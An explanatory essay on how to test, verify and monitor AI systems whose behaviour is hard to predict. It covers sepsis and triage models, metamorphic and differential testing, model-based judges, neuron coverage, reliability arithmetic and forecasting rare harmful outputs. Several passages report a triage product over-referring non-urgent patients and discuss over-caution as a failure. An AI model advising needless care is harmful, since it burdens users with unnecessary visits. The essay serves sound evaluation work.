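# Testing, verifying and monitoring AI systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, and how far voluntary guidance brings this about

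## Why are some AI systems hard to predict, and what can testing, verification and monitoring each show?

Testing, verification, validation and monitoring are ways of finding out whether a system does what it should. All four are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), and in their older uses they rely heavily on engineers' knowledge of how the system works inside. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that aircraft engineers gain most of their confidence from a near-complete understanding of the design, with tests playing a supporting part. Many AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, and their developers lack that understanding. Some of what these systems do is therefore unpredictable, meaning that the developers could not have stated it in advance from the design, even if somebody can explain it afterwards.

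### Where the unpredictability comes from

The most basic source of unpredictability is learning. Hospitals long watched for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with simple clinical rules, and anyone who knew the rule could work out which patients would set off an alarm. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) notes that learned models are now replacing those rules. The developer of such a model chooses the data and the training procedure, and training then sets the numbers that turn a patient's record into a score. Usually, the only way to find out what score an unusual patient will get is to run the model. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that even "frozen" systems can produce any output where the training data were thin, although people often attribute the problem to systems that keep learning after release.

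Random sampling is a second source of unpredictability. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Even at zero, the same request can produce different answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post published by the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the number of requests the server handles at once changes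 the order in which the chip adds up numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that this kind of variation shifts token probabilities noticeably unless they are already close to 0 or 1, so it probably matters more at ordinary temperatures.

Small changes in input can also produce large changes in output. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient descriptions to change the patient's gender or the tone, then asked five language models whether the patient needed care. On the original wording, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the same complaint was written in more emotional or colloquial language.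 Because a rewrite might change something medically relevant, the researchers repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and another model, Qwen2.5-32B, lost 13, while the physicians' own accuracy moved by less than one. All five models were old by the time the paper appeared, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

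When the world changes, the inputs a system receives in use can differ from those it was trained or tested on. This difference is called distribution shift, or drift when it builds up gradually. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model at 24 American hospitals as COVID-19 arrived. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before a hospital's first case and 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left them with sicker patients, and the researchers did not measure accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates the effect of slower change on a sepsis model built on records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 intensive-care patients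 from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its performance on patients from 2008 to 2010 implied.

The last source of unpredictability is interaction with users, tools or other software. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave emergency cases to six language models and let them answer in free text. In 60% of the answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. The final advice therefore depends on the patient's reply, which no developer wrote. Connecting the model to a booking system or a second AI agent adds more such dependencies. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failure" for accidents in which every component works as required but the combination goes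 wrong. Their examples range from Three Mile Island to the CrowdStrike software outage.

### Random, unexplained and unreliable behaviour

A system can be unpredictable without being random. He rewrote the arithmetic so that server load no longer affected it, and all 1,000 runs then produced the same text, yet nobody could have written out that text beforehand by studying the model. Conversely, each throw of a fair die is random, but its maker can still state the odds.

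An explanation of why an AI system failed comes too late to help users avoid the failure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the prediction of AI failures as a research field of its own, gives the example of a delivery robot that never reaches its destination. An engineer may find the cause within the hour, but the sender needed to know before the robot left that it would not arrive.

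Unreliability is also different from unpredictability, because a system can fail often and still fail predictably. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary of terms about trust in autonomous systems, makes this point, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates it with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance of 62.5%. One fails as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, while two show no simple pattern. The owner of the first can keep it on straight roads. The average score doesn't distinguish it from the two with no simple pattern, although the difference matters greatly when deciding where to use them.

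### One triage system, four kinds of check

*Testing* means running a system on chosen inputs and judging what it does. *Verification* is checking that the system meets a stated specification, and formal verification does this by mathematical proof. *Validation* is checking whether the system, and the specification itself, serve the intended use. *Monitoring* means watching inputs, internal states or outputs while the system is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby write that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. In their experience, writing down assumptions about the surrounding world is often the most error-prone part of the job.

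Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, illustrates what testing, verification and monitoring can each show. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature whose functions include advising people how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test using 60 short cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The product was asked to answer with one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases, it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

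That result shows that ChatGPT Health can give dangerously slow advice, since a single instance is enough to prove it. It is weak evidence of how often the product misses emergencies in general. The 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and a worsening asthma attack, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers found no such error in 128 responses on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection.

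A measured failure rate also depends on the question format and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output passes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the same four vignettes, in their basic variant, to six other models. With the original prompt, which required a letter as the answer, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. With a patient-style message and free-text answers, the rate was 50%, but every response counted as a failure had advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. In an earlier experiment by the same group, using an asthma case of their own, free text gave better results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 0 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely.

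Verification checks a system against a written specification. A developer might require that a banner with a crisis line's number appear whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills. Such a banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case listed only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Engineers could verify that the page shows the banner whenever a detector raises a flag. Verifying the detector is harder, because nobody can write a complete rule for which messages come from a person at risk. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly observes that developers have no specification against which to verify general-purpose models.

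A system can also meet its specification and be useless. For example, a program that sends everybody to hospital satisfies the requirement "Never keep an emergency at home". Validation would catch this, and it would include judging how much over-caution the system's purpose allows. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, mostly a scheduled visit to a doctor. The reference answers need validating too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician re-examine 15 answers on which the physician's label had conflicted with the benchmark or the automated judges. The physician's own view of the right care fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6. Those 15 were picked because they were contentious, so the result can't be generalised to the whole benchmark, but it does show that clinicians sometimes disagree about which answer is correct.

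Monitoring starts after a system has passed the other checks. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a monitor for a model that predicts deaths in hospital and tested it on ten years of past records from seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compares patients from a recent 14-day window with those the model learned from, and it does not need data on who later died. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and a shift in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 wave. It detected no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic period as one block. It also detected none when two hospitals upgraded a heart test, perhaps because the upgrade made no difference to the model.

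A monitor of this sort on a triage product could show within days or weeks that users had begun to describe different complaints, or that the share of users sent to the emergency department had doubled. It would miss a person who followed bad advice, stayed at home and got worse, unless the developer heard about it.

### Three cases of unanticipated failure

A failure is unanticipated if its kind or trigger was not on the developers' list when they tested the system. Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's list for ChatGPT Health, so the triage examples below only illustrate how to classify a failure.

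Some failures are of a known kind but have an unknown trigger. Anyone who builds a triage system worries about missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed them when urgency depended on how an illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, its answers identified the early sign of respiratory failure but discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Testers can find such a trigger by trying more, and more varied, inputs because they already know what a missed emergency looks like.

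Some failures are not on any list of risks, but a person would recognise them. Across several scenarios, the crisis banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method of suicide than for patients who had. A developer is unlikely to have listed this failure beforehand, but a clinician who saw the two results side by side would probably notice the problem. A person has to look at the results, because an automatic check for listed failures will miss it.

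Judges who assess outputs one at a time can miss some harms. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a person who consults a language model for so long that they lose some of their own ability to solve problems. Each answer may be excellent, so a judge who reads the answers one by one will approve them all. Over-referral is a milder example. One cautious recommendation looks responsible, and the harm appears only when somebody counts the unnecessary visits, as Gourabathina and colleagues did. More test inputs do not help in such cases, because every output passes. Detecting these harms requires changing what the judges look at or choosing different judges.

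### Binding and non-binding rules

Whether developers use these methods depends partly on who asks them to. Breaking a binding rule carries a legal penalty. Non-binding guidance, which includes principles, guidelines, standards and codes, carries none. For example, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), from two international standards bodies, describes how testers might approach systems that are complex and often poorly specified, but companies are free to ignore it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a named company to follow certain practices, also without legal force. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that their AI systems would undergo internal and external security testing before release. These categories can shift, because a law or contract may later require a standard that was originally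 optional.

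## How can a system be tested when nobody can state the right output?

The simplest test oracle is a known answer. For example, someone testing payroll software works out the tax on one salary by hand and compares it with the software's result. The *test oracle problem* arises when no such answer exists or when getting one takes too much time or money. ISO/IEC's guidelines call it the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

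Ordinary software has this problem too. Someone who writes a program to compute sines doesn't know most of the values in advance, but the sine has an exact definition, so they can check any doubtful value in another way. A learned system usually has no such definition. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that detects malicious software. Even a security professional has trouble classifying a file without running it, and running every file in an isolated environment takes too long.

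Language models make the problem worse. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) points out that their answers are open-ended, several may be acceptable, and the output depends heavily on context and can vary between runs. Human labellers may not agree on what "correct" means. Labelled data are also scarcer. Developers who trained a model from scratch needed thousands of labelled examples and could set some aside for testing, but those who build on a ready-made model often have none. Terragni thinks real confidence often requires millions of test inputs, far more than people can label, because failures can be rare and depend on wording.

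### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, checks a relation between outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. In *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation*, Wotawa (2021) illustrates it with the sine function. Since sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) for every x, a program that returns clearly different values for x and x + 2π has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value.

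The tester starts with a source input x₁ and transforms it into a follow-up input x₂, for example by paraphrasing it. The system f then processes both. The rule has the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

The rule says that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must also be related in a certain way. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers must be the same. A pair that breaks the rule is a violation. The same rule works for any number of inputs, so the method takes little effort.

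Suppose a triage assistant has to choose one of four levels of urgency. A tester pairs each of 1,000 questions with a paraphrase that should receive the same decision, and the assistant's decisions differ in 40 pairs. At most one answer in each of those pairs can be right, so the tester can tell that at least 40 of the 2,000 answers are wrong without knowing any correct answer. The other 960 pairs show only that the assistant was consistent. Both answers in a pair may be right or both may be wrong, so the total number of wrong answers could be anywhere from 40 to 2,000. An assistant that answered "monitor at home" to every question would pass all 1,000 comparisons.

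The lower bound of 40 also holds only if every paraphrase kept the medically relevant facts and only one level is acceptable for each patient. The largest study of the method on language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), shows how often such assumptions fail. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36, and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all old models by the time the study appeared. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and naming the relation between two entities.

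On average, 18% of the tests produced a violation. Rates for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%. The relation with the highest rate swaps two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, which should reverse the answer.

The researchers then examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They had sampled equally from every combination of relation, task and model, so the figure isn't an estimate for all violations. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the software behind the study, reports that between 0% and 70% of violations were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. Many came from bad transformations, such as a simulated spelling mistake that turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile", which is hard to recognise as the same question. Others came from comparing free text. The software counted "son" and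 "successor" as a disagreement, although both correctly describe how Charles II was related to Charles I. If 62% held in the triage example, about 25 of the 40 disagreements would be genuine. The share should be somewhat higher there, because the answers are a fixed choice of four levels, which software can compare exactly. Someone would still have to read the 40 pairs, but that is much less work than labelling 2,000 answers.

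The datasets in this study came with correct answers, so the researchers could also count the errors the method missed. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's first answer was wrong according to the dataset. In another 10%, the first answer was wrong and the relation was violated. Testing a single relation therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong first answers. A model that gets a question wrong often gets its paraphrase wrong in the same way. In 11% of the tests, the relation was violated although the first answer was right, and some of these violations revealed faults that the labelled data alone would not have.

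A more consistent model can even give worse answers. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions. It counted a response as stable if its textual similarity to a reference solution barely changed between versions. Qwen3-30B-A3B was stable most often, in 79.6% of cases, but its average similarity to the reference solutions was only 0.51. Hermes-4-70B averaged 0.67 but was stable in only 50.7% of cases. The ranking of the models means little, because the study used only 19 problems and compared wording rather than correctness. Its design does include a useful control, rerunning the unchanged problem to see how much the output varies by chance. To account for chance, Cho and colleagues instead repeated every test that had produced a violation. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least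 six of ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten.

Metamorphic testing is best at finding unknown triggers for known kinds of failure. For example, the developer of a triage system already worries about missed emergencies, and thousands of automatic rewordings may reveal which phrases cause them. The method can also uncover failures that nobody listed, if they break a general rule. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when a case included normal laboratory results, which would have violated the rule that adding irrelevant information should leave the response unchanged. Someone still has to choose the rules, although language models can now help. The 2026 survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* describes Synedrion, a system in which one AI agent derives test cases from tax law and other agents use them to correct tax software. Metamorphic testing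 does not detect harms that arise from many individually acceptable answers. For example, a triage assistant that consistently sends people to a doctor unnecessarily satisfies the paraphrase rule, because its advice stays the same when a case is reworded.

### Differential testing

*Differential testing* gives the same input to several systems that do the same job. If only one output can be right and two systems disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The tester needs a second system, but not a transformation that preserves meaning.

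Pei and colleagues built a program, DeepXplore, that searches for such disagreements. It might start with a photograph of a red car that two networks both classify as a car. It calculates how small changes to the picture would affect each network's output, then alters the picture so that one network's score for "car" stays high while the other's falls. Limits on the changes keep the picture realistic. The researchers tested 15 networks and found thousands of inputs on which similar networks disagreed. One network for self-driving cars turned left correctly on a bend but steered into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

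Differential testing gives several systems the same input and compares their answers. It can find unknown triggers for failures, and sometimes failures that nobody had listed, because the tester doesn't have to describe the failure in advance. Testers can use the networks' internal numbers to search for inputs that cause disagreement, but the makers of commercial models seldom give outsiders access to those numbers. Comparing answers without such a search doesn't need that access. Either way, a disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong. Systems that learned from similar data may also all make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the test passes.

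### Property-based testing

*Property-based testing* needs only one system and one run per input. The tester states a property that every output must have and then generates many inputs in search of a counterexample. For example, a sorting program must return exactly the items it was given, in ascending order.

Tests of driving systems can work in this way because a crash is a failure in any scenario. Wotawa describes a case study of an automatic emergency brake in which software combined features of the surroundings into 319 simulated scenarios. Nine ended in a crash, and the researchers rated 30 as critical. In one of the crashes, the car in front braked, a pedestrian crossed safely from the left, and the system overlooked a second pedestrian coming from the right. The oracle was the time remaining before a collision, with zero meaning a crash, so no one had to work out the ideal braking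 for each scenario. In another study Wotawa cites, software kept the most dangerous scenarios, varied and recombined them, and tested again.

These tests found combinations of events that nobody had written down, but the testers had specified in advance that the failure to look for was a collision. A car that never moves would also pass. For language models, the method suits outputs with a strict form. Terragni notes that generated code either compiles or doesn't, and either passes its tests or fails them. Few comparable rules exist for medical advice.

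### People and models as judges

When neither a relation nor a property captures what makes an answer good, someone has to read the answer and judge it. People are slow and expensive, so many developers have another language model grade the answers against written criteria. Any mistakes in the grading carry over into the test result.

A model judge's errors can make a system look worse than it is. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human graders, who had the official answers, on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted, often because the answer was correct but lacked detail, and accepted 0.9% that the humans rejected. As a result, GPT-4o scored 72.0% with the human graders and 62.1% with the judge.

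Other judges are too lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24. They also disagreed about which answers were good, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For whether the answers were based on the retrieved documents, the averages were almost identical (1.67 and 1.63) but kappa was still only 0.40, which shows that matching averages can hide many disagreements that cancel out.

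If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the overall score. Let p be the true share of good answers, a the share of good answers that the judge accepts and b the share of bad answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is then q = ap + b(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − b) / (a − b).

In the legal study, a is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and b is 0.9/28.0, or 0.03. Applying the correction changes the pass rate from 62.1% to 72%. This necessarily matches the human figure, because a and b were calculated from the same data, but a tester could apply the same correction to thousands of further answers that no human had graded. The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they can differ between kinds of answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and allows them to vary between groups of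 outputs.

Adding more model judges helps less than one might expect because judges can make the same mistakes, just as differential testing misses faults that systems share. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether language models keep to the norms of research integrity, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. The two judges agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 90.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. The samples differ, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that the judges share some errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It examined 84 cases in which one judge was confidently wrong, and in 73 of them the median verdict of three other language models was the same wrong answer.

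Model judges are also inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that their verdicts changed when they graded the same material repeatedly. In one comparison with human labels, the older model Llama 3.1 averaged 59.1% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and a majority vote over its runs raised this only to 61.4%. Newer and larger models generally did better, though results varied greatly between datasets. Testers can apply metamorphic testing to the judge itself. If it compares two answers, swapping their order should not change which one wins. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes this check in its audit of eight model judges.

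A person who reads answers without set criteria can notice a failure that nobody listed in advance. Grading criteria can prevent this, because a grader asked to mark only correctness may not mention that an answer was cruel. Model judges have the same limit, and the agreement figures above measure how well they apply given criteria, not whether they would notice a new kind of problem. If people or models grade each answer separately, they will miss harms that build up over many acceptable answers, such as over-referral.

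### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Testers also have to decide which inputs to try and when they have tried enough. In ordinary software, *code coverage* gives a partial answer by measuring how much of the program the tests have run. Lines that have not been run may contain faults that the tests could not have found.

Code coverage says little about a neural network, because the behaviour lies in learned numbers rather than in lines of code. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input was enough to run all the code of most systems they tested, while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. They therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

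neuron coverage = (neurons activated by at least one test) / (all neurons).

DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated new neurons, as well as for disagreements, because neurons that stayed inactive during testing might produce untested behaviour. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to tell faces from cars but mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary test photographs would rarely activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together, so testing would miss the mistake. DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

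Later work questioned whether neuron coverage was a useful target. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage, and its own tests found further faults after coverage was complete. Testers therefore cannot use full coverage to decide when to stop. The measure also counts neurons one at a time, so a test set can activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" in separate pictures without ever testing the combination.

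In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) studied whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults, using five networks and four image datasets. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, so that near-identical errors would not inflate the total. On natural images they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults. The variety of the images did correlate with the number of faults, and measuring it required no access to the network.

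*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of generating tests on nine models. Methods that aimed for higher coverage found fewer failures than methods that used the network's gradients to look directly for errors. Retraining on inputs that had raised coverage improved the models no more than retraining on inputs that had not. Coverage-driven tests still had some use, though. Retraining on the failures found by the gradient methods didn't repair those found by the coverage-driven tests, so the two approaches seem to find different weaknesses.

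Defenders of coverage replied that the early measures were too crude. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a measure called NLC, based on how much the outputs of neurons in each layer vary and how they vary together, and reported that it tracked a test set's ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showing that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The 2021 paper avoids this by ignoring inputs that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%.

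Kim and colleagues also question the evidence that NLC tracks faults. The 2021 paper assumed that a set of slightly altered images was weaker than the original test set, and credited NLC with ranking the two correctly. When Kim and colleagues planted 101 artificial faults, the original set detected 44 and the altered set 46. That difference is too small to show that the altered set is better, but it undermines the assumed ranking. Kim and colleagues also note that even a good test set for rare cases can have low coverage, because it leaves out ordinary cases.

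The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that high neuron coverage means few faults remain. Coverage may still help testers find unusual inputs, including triggers that nobody had considered, but they need a separate oracle to recognise a failure. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neuron coverage remains largely unexplored for language models.

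## How much testing does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Even with an oracle that recognises every failure, testers have to decide how many tests are enough. Suppose a triage assistant answers 3,000 test questions without missing an emergency. It may still miss one occasionally, and a short calculation gives the highest failure rate still plausible after this result.

### What a clean test run shows

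Let p be the chance of a failure on any one use. If the trials are independent, the assistant gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

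p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can therefore have 95% confidence that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This means that if it failed more often, at least 95% of tests of this length would have included a failure. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test can't show that. If people use the assistant a million times a day, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 would produce almost 1,000 failures a day.

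At a million uses a day, showing that a system fails less than once a day takes three million trials without a failure, or three days' worth of use. The same ratio holds for any target, so showing that it fails less than once a year takes three years' worth of use without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

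The expected number of failures differs from the probability of at least one. If p is one in a million and people use the assistant a million times a day, the expected number is np = 1 per day. The probability of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 63%. About 37% of days pass without a failure, and some have two or more, which brings the average to one. The two figures are close only when both are small. With three expected failures, the probability of at least one is 95%, which is another way of stating the 3/n rule.

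### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that life-critical systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. The limits are this strict because large fleets fly for so many hours in total. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that if 1,000 aircraft carry a system that fails once in a billion hours, the chance of at least one failure over 30 years is about 10%.

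Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

A developer who fixes each bug as it appears and extrapolates the improvement may still need an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up early and the ones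 that remain are rare. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. A busy chatbot, by contrast, handles so many requests that its developer would have to run an enormous number of tests to match even a few days of use.

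Littlewood and Strigini also asked what somebody should believe about a system that has already run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted so far. Establishing an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first. The formula also works approximately for uses instead of hours. After 3,000 failure-free uses of the triage assistant, the chance that the next million all go well is 3,000/1,003,000, or about 0.3%.

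An observer with good reasons to trust the system before testing can reach a more favourable conclusion, but that conclusion then rests mostly on those reasons rather than on the tests. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. This observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts. A developer's track record adds little. If all n of its earlier products met the target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

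Repairs weaken the evidence further because a repair can introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a repaired program is to run it for a long time again. Retraining a language model can change its answers to questions unrelated to the original failure, so tests the old version passed are weak evidence about the new one.

The best-known application of this reasoning is to self-driving cars. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article, reports that self-driving cars would have to cover this distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a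 half years.

Even that plan is optimistic. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three fatal failures over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. In *Driving to Safety*, the original study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that developers would need to test cars over hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what they wanted to show. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

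Computers have become much faster since 1993, so developers can now simulate far more driving or flying than they could carry out in reality. Looking back after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has moved the limits of what testing can show. In a very long simulated test, however, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the oracle are right. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

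### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations so far treat each trial as a pass or a fail. This leaves out information about language models, which can give different answers to the same request. Two requests may both be refused in a test, even though one would get a harmful answer once in 20 attempts and the other once in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecasts on this difference. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is

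1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even when every pᵢ is low. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high pᵢ, and a larger set of queries is likely to include some with even higher pᵢ. The aim is to predict the highest pᵢ among, say, 100,000 queries when the developer has tested only 1,000.

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then at the top end

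ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set S to 1/n to find the score that one query in n should exceed:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a.

Converting back gives the forecast elicitation probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst of 100 queries to the worst of 1,000 divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries will divide it by 1.5 again. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60. Even if the test produced only refusals, the developer would learn that somebody is likely to find a query that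 fairly often gets an answer instead of a refusal.

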